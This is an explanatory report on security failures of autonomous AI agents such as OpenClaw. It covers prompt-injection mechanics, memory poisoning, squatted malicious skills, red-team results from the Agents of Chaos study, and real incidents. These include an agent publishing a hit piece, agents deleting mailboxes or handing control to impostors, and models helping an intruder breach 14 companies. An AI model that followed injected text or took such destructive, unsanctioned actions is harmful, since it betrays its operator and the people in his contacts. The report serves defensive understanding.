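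Better websites wouldn't have helped Shlegeris or Yue. Shlegeris's desktop gave access to an agent he had sent there, and Yue's mail program carried out valid commands from her own account. These two cases are better compared to a bug in the agent's own software. Part of the problem was ordinary bad design, such as an agent that can delete hundreds of emails but can't be stopped from a phone.

An agent's failures are harder to fix than a bug in an ordinary script. A script that can't find its file prints an error and ends, and if it does something worse, a programmer can find the faulty line. The agents at Cornell responded to the same missing file in many different ways, depending on the model, the harness and the run. Jha and colleagues tried the simplest general fix, stopping every run after a fixed number of steps. A ten-step limit would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns, but it would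 also have cut short 10.6% of the successful runs in which nothing had gone wrong. With a three-step limit, those figures rose to 69.8% and 49.8%.

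## How outsiders take control of someone else's agent

The agents used by Buck Shlegeris, Andrew Bird and Summer Yue did damage without an attacker, but an outsider can cause similar damage on purpose. Sometimes an ordinary flaw in the software around the model gives the outsider access, and the developers can usually fix that with an update. Prompt injection, in which the outsider plants instructions in text that the agent reads, is harder to prevent because an agent has to follow instructions in text to be useful.

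### Why a model follows instructions from strangers

Suppose the man on the train has advertised his old bicycle, and a stranger emails him to ask whether it is still for sale. Below the question, the stranger has added a line asking any AI assistant that reads the email to end its reply with the name of a flower. When his agent next checks his email, the context that the model receives includes the following:

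```
OpenClaw's general instructions     from the developers
AGENTS.md and USER.md               from the man and his agent
"check my email and reply"          from the man
question about the bicycle          from the stranger
request to add a flower             from the stranger
```

A person would see that the last line didn't come from the man. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, and the flower request can influence its output in the same way as the man's message. If the reply ends with "Tulip", the stranger has changed what the agent does without a password or any access to the laptop. This request is harmless, but the stranger could have asked for something worse.

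Developers train models to give an operator's instructions more weight than the contents of an email, but this training produces only a tendency. Harnesses also mark where each piece of text comes from, but the marks are part of the same sequence as the text, and an attacker can imitate them. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a February demonstration of this by the security firm HiddenLayer. An OpenClaw agent that read a prepared web page ran a program without its operator's approval, and the program planted instructions in the agent's later prompts.

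Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for text that it should only read. Strict separation would also defeat the purpose of the agent. The man wanted his agent to act on the dental practice's request to confirm an appointment, although it came from outside. The flower request differs only in that he wouldn't want it followed.

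Shapira and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Developers have still made such attacks succeed less often.

### The lethal trifecta, and what memory adds

What an attacker gains depends on what the agent can reach. Willison calls the combination that allows data theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The man's mailbox provides all three by itself, since it holds his correspondence and can receive messages from anyone and send them to anyone. A browser can also send data out in its requests.

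An attacker who only wants to do damage does not need an agent that can send anything out. If the agent reads strangers' emails and can delete files, an email from the attacker could make it delete the man's photographs.

Between April 2023 and June 2025, Willison saw this kind of data theft demonstrated in 17 AI products and features, three of them in the last few weeks of that period. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left, which they could do because they controlled what their products connected to. An operator who combines a mail program, a browser and a few downloaded skills has in effect built their own product, and probably nobody has tested that combination.

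Limiting where an agent can send data doesn't stop the injection itself. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the requests ChatGPT can send to other computers, but warned that injected text could still affect ChatGPT's answers. Willison welcomed the setting but said its existence implied that ChatGPT's defaults didn't fully protect users against a determined thief.

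An injection can last if the agent saves it to persistent memory. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, commands from the user and the output of skills in the same way, without trust levels or an expiry date. If the man's agent recorded the flower request in USER.md as a preference, it could sign his emails "Tulip" for months after he had deleted the stranger's message. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) warns that such text can keep influencing an agent's plans and actions long after its source has disappeared.

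Memory can also connect parts of the trifecta that occur in separate sessions. An agent might read a stranger's web page in a session without access to the mailbox and save a note about it. The next heartbeat, which can access the mailbox, could then load the note. An operator who checked each session separately might think both were safe.

An agent's memory also contains private data. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had built a website that got Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

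### Twenty researchers against six agents

The fullest account of what outsiders can do to OpenClaw agents is still *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week test that Shapira and colleagues ran in February 2026. Four of the six agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the other two used Claude Opus 4.6. The twenty researchers were told to try to break the agents, which they could reach by email and on the chat service Discord. They found at least ten significant security breaches. In most cases, they just talked to the agents and needed no hidden text or technical skill.

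One of these conversations led to the reset email account described earlier. A researcher who wasn't the agent's operator asked it to keep a fictional password secret. The agent agreed, but then revealed in public that the secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. When she kept pressing, it suggested the reset, which it called the "nuclear" option, and twice asked her to confirm, which she did. The reset left the email in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the operator had to reinstall the mail program by hand. Asking for confirmation before a destructive step is good practice, but the agent asked her instead of its operator.

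Another agent managed an invented person's mailbox, where the researchers had planted sensitive details. It refused to give an outsider the owner's social security number. But when he asked for the email that contained the number, the agent sent him the whole text, including the number, a bank account and medical information. It apparently recognised a suspicious question but failed to notice sensitive content when the request seemed ordinary.

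In a third test, a researcher pretended to be an agent's operator. The agent noticed the deception in a chat where he had already aroused suspicion, but it believed him in a new private chat without that history. On his instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, its character and its records of past contacts, and gave him administrative control.

In the test most relevant to persistent memory, a researcher persuaded an agent to write a shared document of rules with him for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. He could then change the agent's instructions by editing the document, without contacting the agent again. The agent refused to follow his additions about half the time, but it eventually complied in every case after he reworded them. It tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent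 without being asked.

The agents using Claude also carried out most of the file and shell requests they received from a researcher who wasn't their operator.

Many attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of an attempt to override its restrictions, including instructions inside an image and text disguised as a system setting. It also refused to spread a message containing instructions for other agents. Another agent wouldn't forge the sender of an email, even when a researcher presented this as a harmless exercise. The agent that had given away the social security number refused to alter the stored emails, although it was technically able to.

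Some of these successes rested on flawed reasoning. A researcher emailed the two Claude agents, claiming that he was their real operator and that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him, but they checked his story by asking the Discord account he said the impostor controlled. A real impostor would have given them the same reassurance. Each agent then cited the other's conclusion as further support.

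The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers chose their attacks freely, improved them after each refusal and didn't record every failure. They tried impersonation several times before one of them found a version that worked, so a failed attack in the study is weak evidence that an agent was safe. Most of the reported breaches involved the Kimi agents, but the researchers didn't run the same attacks against both models, so this doesn't show that Claude is safer.

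Shapira and colleagues had also gone against OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving strangers access to an agent's chat channels. If they had used the default pairing code, most of the strangers on Discord would have had to use email instead. Because the agents seldom acted unprompted, the study is better evidence of how agents behave under pressure from strangers than of how they behave when left alone.

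### Flaws that gave outsiders control

An attacker who can log in to an agent's gateway can give the agent orders as its operator, without having to trick the model. Logging in was often easy in the first weeks of OpenClaw's popularity. On 25 January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to anyone on the internet. According to MITRE, he could read the agents' configuration files, which contained credentials for connected services. By chatting with an agent, he could also run commands with administrator rights inside its container.

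The gateway is closed to other machines by default, so many of those operators had presumably opened it themselves, perhaps to reach their agents from elsewhere. Even after an operator closes the page, anyone who has copied the configuration file can keep using the credentials until the operator replaces each of them.

Operators who kept the gateway closed were exposed to a different flaw, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. The security company DepthFirst discovered it in late January. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. If an operator clicked a prepared link or visited a malicious site, an attacker could obtain the login token for the operator's gateway, then change the sandbox settings and run commands. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before it became public, according to the University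 of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

On 26 February, Oasis Security announced another method of attack. Its *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how any website an operator visited could silently take control of his agent without his clicking or installing anything. The gateway trusted connections from the operator's own computer, which included connections from web pages open in his browser. The researchers demonstrated the full attack and estimated that, for a typical software developer, it amounted to losing control of the whole workstation. The attacker could search private messages for access keys, copy files and run commands on any connected device.

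OpenClaw's developers released a fix in version 2026.2.25 within 24 hours, which was fast for a project that relied largely on volunteers. But the fix protects only the operators who install it. A company can update the computers it manages, while a person who set up an agent in January and forgot about it may still be running the January version.

Researchers found and reported these flaws, and their demonstrations don't show how many operators have suffered criminal attacks. MITRE classed most of the techniques it investigated as "demonstrated" and only a few as "realized", meaning that somebody has used them in a real attack. The realized techniques included attacks through downloaded software, including skills.

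### Malicious skills and invented names

An attacker who publishes a malicious skill doesn't need a flaw in OpenClaw, because the operator installs the skill himself and it runs with all the agent's permissions. In early February 2026, researchers found more than 1,000 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, according to Oasis Security. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools and productivity aids, but installed programs that stole passwords or gave the attacker a way back in.

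Far more skills are badly made than malicious. Wang and colleagues cite Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills contained at least one vulnerability. A vulnerable skill does nothing harmful by itself, but an attacker could exploit it later.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can install a fake skill even when its operator asks for a well-known one. If the operator uses the skill's everyday name, the model has to work out the exact registered name, and it often produces one that doesn't exist. Different models tend to invent the same name. An attacker can find out which one, register it, and wait for agents to download whatever he has put there.

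In a test of 14 skills on ClawHub, an OpenClaw agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an unregistered name in 127 of 140 requests. The rate would be lower for skills in general, because the researchers picked skills whose names seemed likely to cause this error. But one of them was the second most downloaded skill on the site, with 212,000 installations. In 40 attempts across four models, OpenClaw agents never produced the right name for that skill, and they produced the same wrong name 38 times.

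The researchers then tested whether an agent that had installed a squatted skill, meaning one under an invented name, would run harmful code from it:

| Model in OpenClaw | Installed the squatted skill | Ran the harmful code once installed | Overall success of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |

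GPT-5.4 was the only model that fully inspected the skill's code before running it, and it sometimes refused to run it. The percentages are rough because each row covers only ten runs. Programming assistants had the same weakness when they downloaded public software projects, and attacks on six assistants succeeded in 20% to 65% of runs.

Spira and colleagues put only harmless copies of the real skills on ClawHub and kept the dangerous versions on their own machine, so they didn't test whether ClawHub would catch a malicious skill. ClawHub's operators replied in May that registering a name isn't enough for an attack, because the site scans releases and blocks malicious ones. The researchers countered that others had got past such scans with fairly simple techniques.

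OpenClaw's developers closed the report as out of scope, because their security policy treats any skill the operator installs as trusted. That rule is reasonable for a skill the operator chose, but this operator had asked for a different one. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub also ruled the problem outside their reward programmes for security flaws. GitHub attributed it to the behaviour of models and agents, and Anthropic to applications made by others. Google passed the report to a product team. The researchers found that agents made far fewer such mistakes when they searched for a project before downloading it, so a harness that required a search could probably prevent many of these attacks.

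### What current injection tests show

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than those of a year ago. The security firm Gray Swan tests how often an attacker succeeds when allowed repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an early set of results, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.6, the Claude model in *Agents of Chaos*.

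| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate of the attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
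| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted programming environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

The two Gray Swan tests may not be the same, so the fall from 33.6% to 2.0% may overstate or understate the progress by an unknown amount. How well a model resists attacks also depends heavily on the environment it works in. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment, but in a graphical interface 57.1% of attacks succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

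Repeated attempts matter because a stranger can send the man's agent any number of emails. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%, so in some situations the model seems to resist however often the attacker tries.

The strongest results come from a comparison that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers tried 72 hidden attacks ten times each. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, which also checks actions automatically. Without those checks, attempts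 against Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance seems to come from the models themselves.

That is good news for someone who connects one of these models to OpenClaw and so gets the model without Claude Code's checks. But the comparison is limited, because the testers used their own connection to the browser, without the safeguards in both companies' browser products, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards. Zero successes in 72 attacks could also still mean that about 4% of similar attacks would succeed.

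An attacker isn't restricted to a fixed list of attacks. On 26 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the results, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison (2026) gives Rehberger's success rate as 80%. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the underlying counts as three or four successes in five runs, depending on the variant. Five runs are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an attacker can still get through after a test records no successful attacks.

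Even an attack that very rarely succeeds will have some victims if it reaches enough agents. If 100,000 agents read the same malicious page and the attack succeeded 0.09% of the time, the attacker would control about 90 of them. For this reason Willison considers even 99% protection a failing grade in security, and prefers to remove one part of the trifecta. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results before he considers the problem solved.

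Most of these figures come from Anthropic's models, but OpenClaw operators can choose others. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested OpenClaw with six models in 47 attack scenarios, only some of which involved prompt injection. Without added protection, between 17% and 83% of the attacks failed, depending on the model. An operator who switches to a cheaper model may therefore also change how easily strangers can control the agent.

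### Why a hijacked agent is a problem for other people

The operator also puts other people at risk, because his agent holds their information and acts under his name. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent gave an outsider a list of planted emails, one of which contained a personal secret about another researcher. People who write to the man on the train are exposed in the same way, and they have no say in whether an agent reads his mailbox or how well he protects it.

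A hijacked agent's messages also benefit from people's trust in its operator. After the two weeks of testing, a researcher impersonating an agent's operator told the agent about an invented emergency, made accusations against a named person, and asked it to warn everyone. Shapira and colleagues report that the agent emailed its entire contact list, and within minutes several recipients asked about the message. It also tried to publish the story on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and failed only because its account happened to be suspended. The accused person didn't exist, but the agent could have spread a false accusation against a real person just as quickly.

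The operator's computer is valuable even to an attacker who doesn't want his data. Spira and colleagues are mainly worried about botnets, networks of hijacked computers that one attacker controls. Criminals have long used them to overload websites, mine cryptocurrency and extort money. By registering just one of the invented skill names, an attacker could add many computers to a botnet without knowing whose they were. The researchers didn't build a botnet, but they showed on a test machine that each step works.

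The people affected would trace all of this to the operator, because the emails come from his address, the attacks on websites from his internet connection, and the requests to the model from his account. His best defence would be the agent's transcripts, but these are on the computer that the attacker controlled, and the attacker could have told the agent to delete them.

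## What operators add: instructions, inattention and intent

An operator can contribute to harm without giving instructions on the day it happens, because his instruction files and schedules stay in effect until somebody changes them. If the man on the train once wrote in SOUL.md that his agent should never back down, that line would still be in the agent's context months later, when his landlord complains about a late payment.

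Harm is deliberate if the operator wanted it, and careless if he didn't but could have foreseen it and did too little to prevent it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether he would have stopped the agent if he had seen the action in advance. Some cases fall in between. For example, Andrew Bird, whose agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking, had asked about the result but not the method. If an operator knows that his agent has harmed somebody and leaves it running, any further harm is hard to excuse as carelessness.

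### An operator who didn't want to be asked

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word post attacking Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh saw the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting code he had rejected. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's explanation in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog.

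The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. Its job was to find bugs in such projects and submit fixes. It ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't reach the operator's personal data. This was a sensible precaution, but it didn't protect Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. One might have seen only some routine bug fixes, and another only part of a blog post.

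The operator had the agent set up and manage scheduled jobs for almost everything. The agent also kept a public blog about its work so that the operator could check its progress there instead of receiving messages. As a result, the attack was already public by the time the operator could read it.

Most messages from Rathbun's operator were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me", telling it to stop checking in. Summer Yue, by contrast, had told her agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted her email anyway.

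After the attack drew criticism, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional". The agent stayed online for six days after publishing the attack, and the operator didn't explain why. It's fair to call the operator's conduct before the attack careless, but carelessness doesn't explain those six days. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it.

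### The persona file

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which began "Your a scientific programming God!" The file included instructions to have strong opinions, be brief and funny, swear occasionally, not stand down when right, and champion free speech. Its only firm rule was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and it allowed everything else. The writer Theahura, whom Shambaugh quotes, called this "a very tame configuration". The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model to ignore its training.

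It is unclear who wrote each line. OpenClaw's default persona file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, the social network for agents, and may have picked up ideas there. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment", and language models rarely make spelling mistakes. The operator may have written that line and forgotten, or may have been playing down their own part. Either way, they could have read the file at any time.

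The file probably made a hostile reply more likely, but one case isn't enough to tell by how much. Nobody has run the same agent with the default file to see whether it would have behaved differently, and many other operators have presumably written something similar without their agents attacking anyone.

### Who decided to publish the attack

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave his odds for each:

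| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | It was active day and night, produced long posts very quickly, and later apologised | The operator's account is anonymous and nobody can check it |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout, and waited six days to come forward | There was little reason to expect that the post would attract attention |
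| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before | The activity continued for longer than a person could stay awake |

The best evidence is the agent's public record on GitHub. An earlier post on The Shamblog shows that the agent worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period. No person works like that, so even 5% may be too high for the third explanation.

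The record is much weaker evidence against the second explanation. The operator could have ordered the attack in one short message during the first eight hours, and the rest of the record would look the same. The post's false details and typical AI style don't help distinguish the explanations either, because the agent would have written the post in both cases. The lack of further attacks is evidence against an operator who wanted to cause trouble. The agent commented that its operator's guidance came only after the incident, but it also claimed in the same exchange to have deployed itself, so its account is weak evidence.

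Some of Shambaugh's readers thought a person had been more involved. One, Évelyne, found the attack too different in tone from the rest of the agent's blog. She suggested that the operator was role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally, and had the character retaliate. In her experience, Claude Opus lost track of much simpler stories, so she doubted that an agent could have done this alone. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, which would have given an operator a financial motive. Shambaugh thinks opportunists are more likely to have created the coin.

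The role-playing theory fits the lines in the persona file that sound human. The argument from the model's limits is weaker, because agents were already completing long tasks unattended by then. The operator's messages and the agent's full logs could settle the question, but the operator published only the persona file and a description of the messages. Without the logs, the 75% figure remains a considered guess by the person the agent attacked. He is less careful at the start of each of his posts, where he states that the agent acted "autonomously".

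Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people think, because either anyone can now easily order a personal attack or an agent can produce one that nobody ordered. That is true for the person attacked, but the difference matters for prevention. A rule that a person must approve every public post would have stopped a careless operator's agent, but not an operator who wanted the attack.

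Ars Technica, one of the news outlets that covered the story, carelessly published quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article, and the reporter responsible apologised publicly.

### Moltbook, where people could post as agents

To support the third explanation, Shambaugh cited an estimate that 54% of the activity on Moltbook came from people pretending to be bots. The study he referred to had a narrower finding.

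Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents there appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and writing manifestos against humanity. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity, a hypothetical point after which humans can no longer control AI progress.

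Moltbook's claim of 1.5 million agents was misleading. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated them all, or about 88 agents per account. Moltbook's documentation ruled out posts by people, but its database was open to the internet, and anyone who found it could post as any agent.

Even the agents that ran on their own were following somebody's instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. Its operator installs a skill, which has the agent add Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist. The agent then regularly downloads a list of steps from Moltbook's server and carries them out. Moltbook's owners could therefore change what thousands of agents did by editing one file, and when they redesigned it in March, the number of daily posts halved. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as to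 upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step.

Some behaviour that looked spontaneous had the same origin. Before a shutdown at the end of January, 17.2% of posts referred to the operator in phrases such as "my human", which many readers found touching or sinister. Li traced the phrase to Moltbook's suggestions for what to post about.

### What the timing of posts can show

Li tried to separate the agents that ran on their own from those that people were prompting. An agent that posts on its heartbeat should leave fairly even gaps between posts, whereas a person prompts it at odd moments. The study measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps, a measure of how much they vary, by the average gap:

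```
gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours:     0 / 4   = 0
gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours:    5.2 / 4 = 1.3
```

Li classed agents with a score below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six most famous phenomena on the site, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

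The 54.8% is a share of the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. Another 82% of the agents that posted or commented had too few posts to classify, so the human-influenced group is about 5,400 of nearly 56,000. "Human-influenced" means only that a person seems to have prompted the agent at irregular times, as Rathbun's operator did, and Rathbun was certainly an agent.

The method has no confirmed cases to check against. Li tests it mainly against the shutdown, which lasted 44 hours and forced every operator to log in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which suggests that irregular timing does reflect human attention to some extent. But Li also attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents needing no manual work and coming back before the people did, which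 contradicts the first account. The shutdown may also have distorted the scores. If the calculation counted the 44 hours as a gap between posts, an agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown would score at least 1.0 and look human-influenced.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that a program's timing can be just as irregular as a person's. They examined the 100 most active agents still running in March. By their measure, 99 had irregular timing, but they were clearly automated. One had performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. The team counted comments as well as posts, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Li's.

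Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, got much lower numbers from the site's first week:

| Study | Agents covered | Sign of human control | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 9,838 with at least five posts | Score above 1.0 | 54.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | 10,659 linked to an active Twitter account | Score above 1.0 | 20.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | The same 10,659 | At least three of four signs, such as few posts at night | 8.8% |

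The first two rows use the same threshold. Part of the difference must arise because at least half of the agents in the second study had posted no more than twice. Two posts have only one gap between them, so there is no variation to measure. The studies don't support any single figure for how much of Moltbook was human. Timing can show that a program was running, as it did for MJ Rathbun, but not who chose what the program would write.

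An operator who sends an agent to such a site also exposes it to other people's instructions. In 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a language model classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That total is probably too high, because human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about the manipulative category, which was by far the largest. The 1.48% classified as malicious is more reliable, because security experts checked those posts by hand. They included attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to install untrusted skills. At that rate, an agent that reads 70 posts would see about one malicious post. Spammers could also crowd out everyone else, at one point with about 5,000 posts in a minute.

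### What agents pick up from their operators

Operators also influence their agents without writing any instructions. Luo and colleagues compared each agent's posts on Moltbook with its owner's posts on Twitter. They measured 43 features, such as favourite topics, moral vocabulary, mood and sentence length, and found a statistically significant resemblance in 37. Owners who wrote a lot about cryptocurrency, or wrote gloomily, tended to have agents that did the same.

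The resemblance was slight, with a median correlation of 0.067 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The study cites an earlier estimate, though, that one person's writing styles on two platforms correlate at only about 0.10 to 0.15. The result also held for most features among the half of the agents without public profile text, so visible instructions don't seem to explain it. The researchers suggest that agents absorb their owners' habits from everyday conversations and files. But they couldn't read the agents' private persona files, so deliberate instructions may still account for some of the resemblance.

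The same process can leak private information without an attacker. About a third of the agents (34.6%) revealed something personal about their owners that wasn't in their public profiles, such as an occupation, a health problem or money trouble. Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to do this. If the man on the train used his agent to argue with his landlord and then let it post on Moltbook, it might well mention his rent.

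### From ChaosGPT to fourteen companies

The best-known early case of an operator openly asking for harm is ChaosGPT, an Auto-GPT agent that somebody told to "destroy humanity" in 2023. It only searched the web for destructive weapons and posted a few tweets. The operator may have meant the instruction as a joke or a provocation, but as far as anyone could tell, that wasn't why the agent failed.

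In 2026 an amateur achieved far more with much vaguer instructions. The owner of a hacked server found that the amateur was using it to attack other systems, copied the intruder's working folder and gave it to security researchers at OpenAnalysis (OALABS). The folder contained logs of more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, including the prompts, the commands and the models' written reasoning. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the logs document break-ins at 14 or more companies.

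The agents did most of the technical work. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* gives the division of labour, which was roughly as follows:

| Participant | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Looked for weaknesses, wrote software to exploit them, collected passwords and data, and wrote a report on each victim |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Researched criminal markets, reviewed reports and checked the intruder's own machines for suspicious programs |
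| The intruder | Supplied targets, goals and some credentials, and gave short orders |

A typical order from the intruder was "recon this", which meant that Claude should look for ways into a system. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that the agent provided much of the structure and technical skill he seemed to lack. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name, and later revealed his home internet address to it, both of which an experienced criminal would be unlikely to do.

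He wasn't a complete beginner, though. He regularly stole other people's Claude installations, and the one he used most had belonged to a web developer whose server he had compromised in February. The thefts also weakened Anthropic's control over him. Closing the developer's account would have cut off one of his victims, and he had other stolen copies he could use instead.

As far as the logs show, he made no money from the break-ins, though the companies still had to deal with them. Help Net Security found no confirmation that he sold data or collected a ransom, and Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, reports that an attempt to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency failed.

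### Where the safeguards intervened

In those 1,000 or more sessions, the logs recorded nine policy violations for Claude and one for Codex, or about one for every hundred sessions. The models objected more often than this count shows, because Codex also refused several requests that it leaves out, including one to scan live targets without authorisation.

Most of the recorded violations came when the intruder asked how to profit from data he had already stolen, and he usually got an answer in the end. In one session, Claude wrote a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay.

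The earlier requests were harder to judge. Companies pay security professionals to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and these professionals ask for much the same things as the intruder did. The model couldn't check whether the intruder had permission. OALABS's researchers aren't sure that a person could always tell an intruder from a professional by the requests alone. They oppose broader refusals, partly because Claude blocked some of their work on a tool to analyse the logs. They also expect criminals to turn to less restrictive models anyway.

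That is a reasonable concern, but this intruder chose Claude and Codex although less restrictive models were available. Cisco's security researchers, Talos, studied logs that other hackers had left exposed, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that most of those hackers also used closed models. The sample is biased towards this result because Talos collected logs from programs such as Claude Code and Codex. Still, if criminals prefer the best closed models, refusals by those models would at least force them to use worse ones.

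Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* also describes safeguards that took effect too late. One man with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for overloading websites with traffic. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions for this purpose. His first requests, like the intruder's early ones, had a plausible innocent explanation. The model objected more and more strongly as his aims became clear, but it had already delivered the basic tool.

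### How much the operator's skill still matters

Talos concluded that a person's existing skill largely determines what AI lets them achieve. Novices produced malicious tools that technically worked but that they couldn't improve or repair, while experts built systems that surprised the researchers. One man fell between the two groups, knowing a lot about bulk email but little about programming. A model built his whole mailing system, but the system had constant faults, and in many sessions the model was fixing problems it had caused earlier.

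Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) found that investigators can no longer judge who is behind an operation by how sophisticated it is. Its examples include an activist using stolen access keys, several people who were after money, and a state spy. Each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have taken a team of specialists a year earlier.

Both findings can be true if AI helps beginners a lot and experts even more. Experts would then stay ahead, but a beginner's attack in 2026 may look like an expert's from 2024. Beginners may also be more capable than this evidence suggests. OALABS and Talos could study these amateurs only because the amateurs had left their logs where others could find them, so any more careful ones would be missing from both reports.

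### What changed between 2023 and 2026

ChaosGPT and the intruder's agents had the same basic parts:

| | ChaosGPT, 2023 | MJ Rathbun, 2026 | The intrusions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's, from early 2023 | Several, from different providers | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Harness | Auto-GPT | OpenClaw | Claude Code and Codex |
| Operator's request | Destroy humanity | Fix bugs in scientific software | Break into companies and steal data |
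| Result | Searches and tweets | A published attack on a volunteer | At least 14 companies compromised |

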